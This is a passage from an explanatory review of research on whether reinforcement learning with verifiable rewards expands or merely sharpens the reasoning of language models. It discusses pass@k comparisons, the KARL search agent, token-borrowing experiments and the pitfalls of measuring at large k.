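| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model. Some gains and losses would appear even if training had changed nothing. If someone samples the same model twice, a problem that it solves once in k attempts, on average, has a 23% chance of appearing as a gain and a 23% chance of appearing as a loss. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses. For ProRL and Skywork, the imbalance is far too large to be due to chance. For Phi-4 and OLMo, it could easily be due to chance, so it is less certain that RLVR always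 makes a model unable to solve some problems it could solve before.

The counts also make gains look rarer than they were, because ProRL's starting model already solved three quarters of the problems and left only a quarter to gain. Training lost 6.8% of the solved problems and gained 5.7% of the unsolved ones. Some of the unsolved problems were also poor candidates for RLVR. With the earlier version of ProRL, there were 805 problems that neither model solved, and 329 of these came from a quiz about facts. Rewarding correct answers can hardly teach a model a fact that is not in its parameters.

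On a set of generated puzzles, the result varied by task. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL was right 96% of the time at the first attempt and its starting model 12%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% at the first attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other tasks, including a larger graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

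Wu and colleagues suggest that on those three tasks the starting model could do the separate steps but rarely combined them into a complete solution. Training may instead have taught the model to write answers in the form the checker accepts. The starting model often wrote a correct answer in the wrong form, for example with a fraction in another notation, and the researchers changed the prompts and the answer-checking code to allow for this. The original ProRL evaluation lacked these changes, so some of the advantage it reported on such puzzles may have come from formatting.

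The result also depends on how long the model is trained. Wu and colleagues followed another 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO. On a set of olympiad problems, it had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, some intermediate versions had more gains than losses but the final ones did not, so someone who stopped training at one of those intermediate versions would have reported expansion.

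Supervised training did better by this measure. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with supervised training and, separately, with DAPO. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 63% of the Minerva problems, the supervised model 67%, and the DAPO model 55%. With one attempt, the DAPO model was ahead, 41% to 36%. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning beat its base model at every k. One would expect this if the worked solutions supply information that a reward for correct answers does not.

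After supervised training or RLVR, models could solve some mathematics contest problems they had failed before, but failed others they had solved. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a base model, a version with supervised training, and a version with both supervised training and RLVR, giving each model 640 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. Each model failed on some problems that another solved. Letting models run code raised pass@k considerably, but the models trained by reinforcement learning still eventually lost their lead over models without that training.

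### A search agent that improved at every k

Yue and colleagues suggest that training a model through many turns of interaction with an environment might get past the limit they describe. In *KARL* (2026), Databricks AI Research used this kind of training to teach GLM 4.5 Air, an open language model, to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The model writes a query, reads the results and decides what to look for next. When the record of its search becomes too long, it summarizes the record and continues from the summary.

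One version trained for three rounds on biomedical questions that call for a written report. Each report gets a score for the expected facts it contains, so the researchers used max@k, the best score among k attempts, instead of pass@k. Every round raised max@k at every k they tested, up to 16. After the third round, one attempt by the trained model scored as well as the best of eight by the starting model, and the best of two by the trained model scored higher than the best of sixteen by the starting model.

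The researchers argue that sharpening would have raised the score at k = 1 and left it nearly unchanged at large k. However, 16 is a small k for this test. In the mathematics experiments, the trained models were often still ahead at 16 attempts, and the base models needed tens or hundreds to catch up. The KARL curves may stop before they would have crossed. A graded report can also improve by including a few more facts, which is a weaker gain than solving a problem that had been out of reach.

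Another version of KARL was trained on questions with a single correct answer, and its accuracy on the benchmark rose from 44.7% to 59.6%. Of the questions that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model answered 37.2% correctly at least once in 16 attempts. The researchers had removed such questions from the training set, so the improvement must have carried over from others. But an unchanged model would also reach 37.2% if its true success rate on those questions were 2.9% per attempt. The rise in accuracy is real, but the 37.2% is weak evidence that the questions had been beyond the starting model.

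The more interesting result comes from an experiment that split the work between two models, one to search and one to write the summaries.

| Model that searches | Summaries by the starting model | Summaries by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Trained model | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Better summaries account for most of the improvement. The starting model could already write summaries, but a long search can depend on several in a row, and one that leaves out the key evidence can ruin the search. A moderate improvement in this existing skill could therefore make some searches succeed that almost never did before.

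### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places in a response where RLVR makes the difference. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated responses using both the base and trained models. At each step, they compared each model's most likely next token given the text so far. If the two tokens matched, they sampled the next token from the base model's probabilities. Otherwise, they used the trained model's most likely token.

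The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and the base model wrote the rest, including most of the working. Accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

Borrowing 4% of the tokens is a larger intervention than it sounds. The joint responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained about 250 borrowed ones, and each borrowed token affected everything the base model wrote afterwards. On its own, the base model wrote responses half as long.

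Several simpler interventions recovered much less of the gain:

- Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model habitually does, gave 13.2%.
- Adding the base model's own favourite token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening, gave 14.7%.
- Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the way the trained model stops to check its work, reduced accuracy to 4.5%.

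In successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Only about 2% were openings and pauses such as "Alright" and "Wait". The trained model contributes by choosing a token that suits the context, which a rule about particular words can't imitate.

Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpening in the literal sense of making the base model's likely responses much more likely. They used power sampling, which aims to draw whole responses in proportion to the base model's probability for them raised to the fourth power. On an easier set of problems this recovered 18% of the gain from RLVR, and on AIME it brought no consistent improvement. RLVR therefore does more than amplify what is already likely under the base model. Most supporters of the sharpening view could accept this, because they claim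 only that the base model can find the solutions, and a reward can favour a correct response that has a low probability under the base model.

The result also does not demonstrate a new ability. The joint procedure uses the trained model at every step, so whatever RLVR added is still present, and the experiment shows where in the text it acts. Zhang and colleagues say that their findings do not establish that RLVR creates reasoning the base model lacked.

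The two descriptions may apply to the same change at different scales. Suppose a solution depends on 20 choices and the base model makes each one well 70% of the time. It solves the problem in 0.08% of attempts, so 256 attempts would probably all fail. If training raises each choice to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. This modest sharpening of each choice would look like a new ability to someone who measured only solved problems. Selection on butterfly eyespot size similarly built new combinations from existing variation.

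The joint procedure also kept more of the base model's coverage. The table gives the percentage of the 120 AIME problems solved within k attempts.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model | Joint procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

The trained model's lead disappears at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the joint procedure is still about 6 points ahead of the trained model. Using the base model for some whole responses and the trained model for the others did not produce this gain. The joint procedure's advantage over the base model at 256 attempts is less certain, since its confidence interval just includes zero. Still, the result suggests that the better choices RLVR teaches can be separated from the loss of coverage that comes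 with it. If so, the crossing curves do not prove that the model learned nothing new.

### What a large k measures

A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still have a low but nonzero success rate, though people often call such a problem unsolvable for the model. A model with a 1% success rate has an 85% chance of failing 16 attempts in a row, and even 1,024 straight failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of almost 0.3%.

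Strictly speaking, no problem is impossible for a language model, because the last step in computing its output, a function called softmax, turns scores into probabilities and gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite answer therefore has some probability before and after training, as Wu and colleagues point out, and training can only change how large it is. So arguments about whether a solution "exists" in the base model are about how often it appears.

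Some of the failures at large k may come from the sampling procedure rather than the model. At each step, most of these experiments keep only enough of the most likely tokens to cover 95% of the probability. If one token has a probability of 96%, no other token can be sampled, including one that would otherwise appear 3% of the time.

Lucky guesses are a more serious difficulty. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model with worthless reasoning that hit the right number once in 1,000 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts, and would almost certainly have one in 8,192. Even if it hit the right number only once in 10,000 attempts, it would have a 56% chance in 8,192. A model that varies its wrong answers gets more of these hits than one that repeats the same number. Wu and colleagues found that RLVR made final answers less varied in every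 comparison they report, so luck probably favours the starting model at very large k.

Yue and colleagues tried to rule out luck by reading the reasoning. The base model solved seven AIME problems in less than 5% of its attempts. They could judge the reasoning clearly for six of these, and five of the six had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. For the trained model the figure was four out of six. Deng and colleagues also read a random sample of responses and found that most of the correct answers had valid reasoning. These checks make it unlikely that luck explains the whole effect at a few hundred attempts, but they cover few problems and are weaker evidence against luck at k = 8,192.

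Programming provides better evidence than mathematics because a wrong program will rarely pass every test by accident. The trained models lost their lead there too. On one set of programming problems, with 2,048 attempts per problem, ProRL's earlier version gained 10 problems and lost 21 relative to its base model. So the loss of coverage is probably real, even if luck exaggerates it in mathematics.

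Another remedy is to count an attempt only when both the answer and the written reasoning are valid. According to Tu and colleagues, the gains from RLVR often look larger by this measure than when only the answer counts. They warn that the written reasoning need not reflect the computation that produced the answer. A person or another model must also judge thousands of long arguments, and the judge's mistakes affect the result.

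Two models compared at equal k can also use different amounts of computing. The 32-billion-parameter DAPO model wrote 4,989 tokens per response on average and its base model 1,426, so the base model could have made three and a half attempts with the tokens DAPO used for one. ProRL's training instead shortened responses, from 10,422 tokens to 6,479. A test problem and its answer may also have been on the web before pretraining, in which case a base model may have memorized the answer. Tu and colleagues report that several well-known gains from RLVR shrank or disappeared once they matched the number of attempts, the prompts and the test versions, and treated contaminated tests as tests of memory.

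### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Yue and colleagues and the KARL researchers propose essentially the same test, whether the trained model still leads when k is large, but they disagree about how large k must be. A supporter of sharpening can always respond to a lead at 16 attempts by asking for 1,000, and then for a million. Since the starting model assigns every answer some probability, it must eventually catch up on any problem that the trained model can solve. The test is therefore meaningful only if both sides agree on k in advance.

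Supporters of sharpening would presumably have to concede if a trained model, with k fixed at several thousand, gained many more problems than it lost. The tasks would have to be ones where guessing is hopeless, and the model could not have been given solutions from a teacher. The three puzzle tasks on which ProRL kept its lead come close to meeting these conditions, as does the Manufactoria experiment, in which the starting model had solved none of the test problems. But each covers a narrow set of similar puzzles, and none shows a broad gain in mathematical reasoning.

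Supporters of expansion would have to concede if starting models, given enough attempts, still matched the trained models after long training on problems the starting models had almost never solved, and if the reasoning was checked as well as the answers. ProRL was meant to be the favourable case for expansion, but its starting model caught up on most of the tasks. This counts against the stronger claims for prolonged training. It does not show that a different mixture of problems would fail, because the results in constructed tasks depended heavily on the mixture.

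Reporting how much training raises the success rate on each problem would be more informative. A solution that appears once in 2,000 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot check which attempt is correct. If training makes it appear in half of the attempts, the model has become more useful in practice, whatever the change is called.

The evidence comes from open models, most with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Of these systems, KARL is the closest to the strongest commercial ones. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 on Databricks' own set of search tasks by combining ten attempts into one answer. That comparison measures how good the trained agent is, but not whether its starting model would have caught up with more attempts. To test this on a leading commercial model, researchers would need to sample from the version before RLVR, which companies rarely release.
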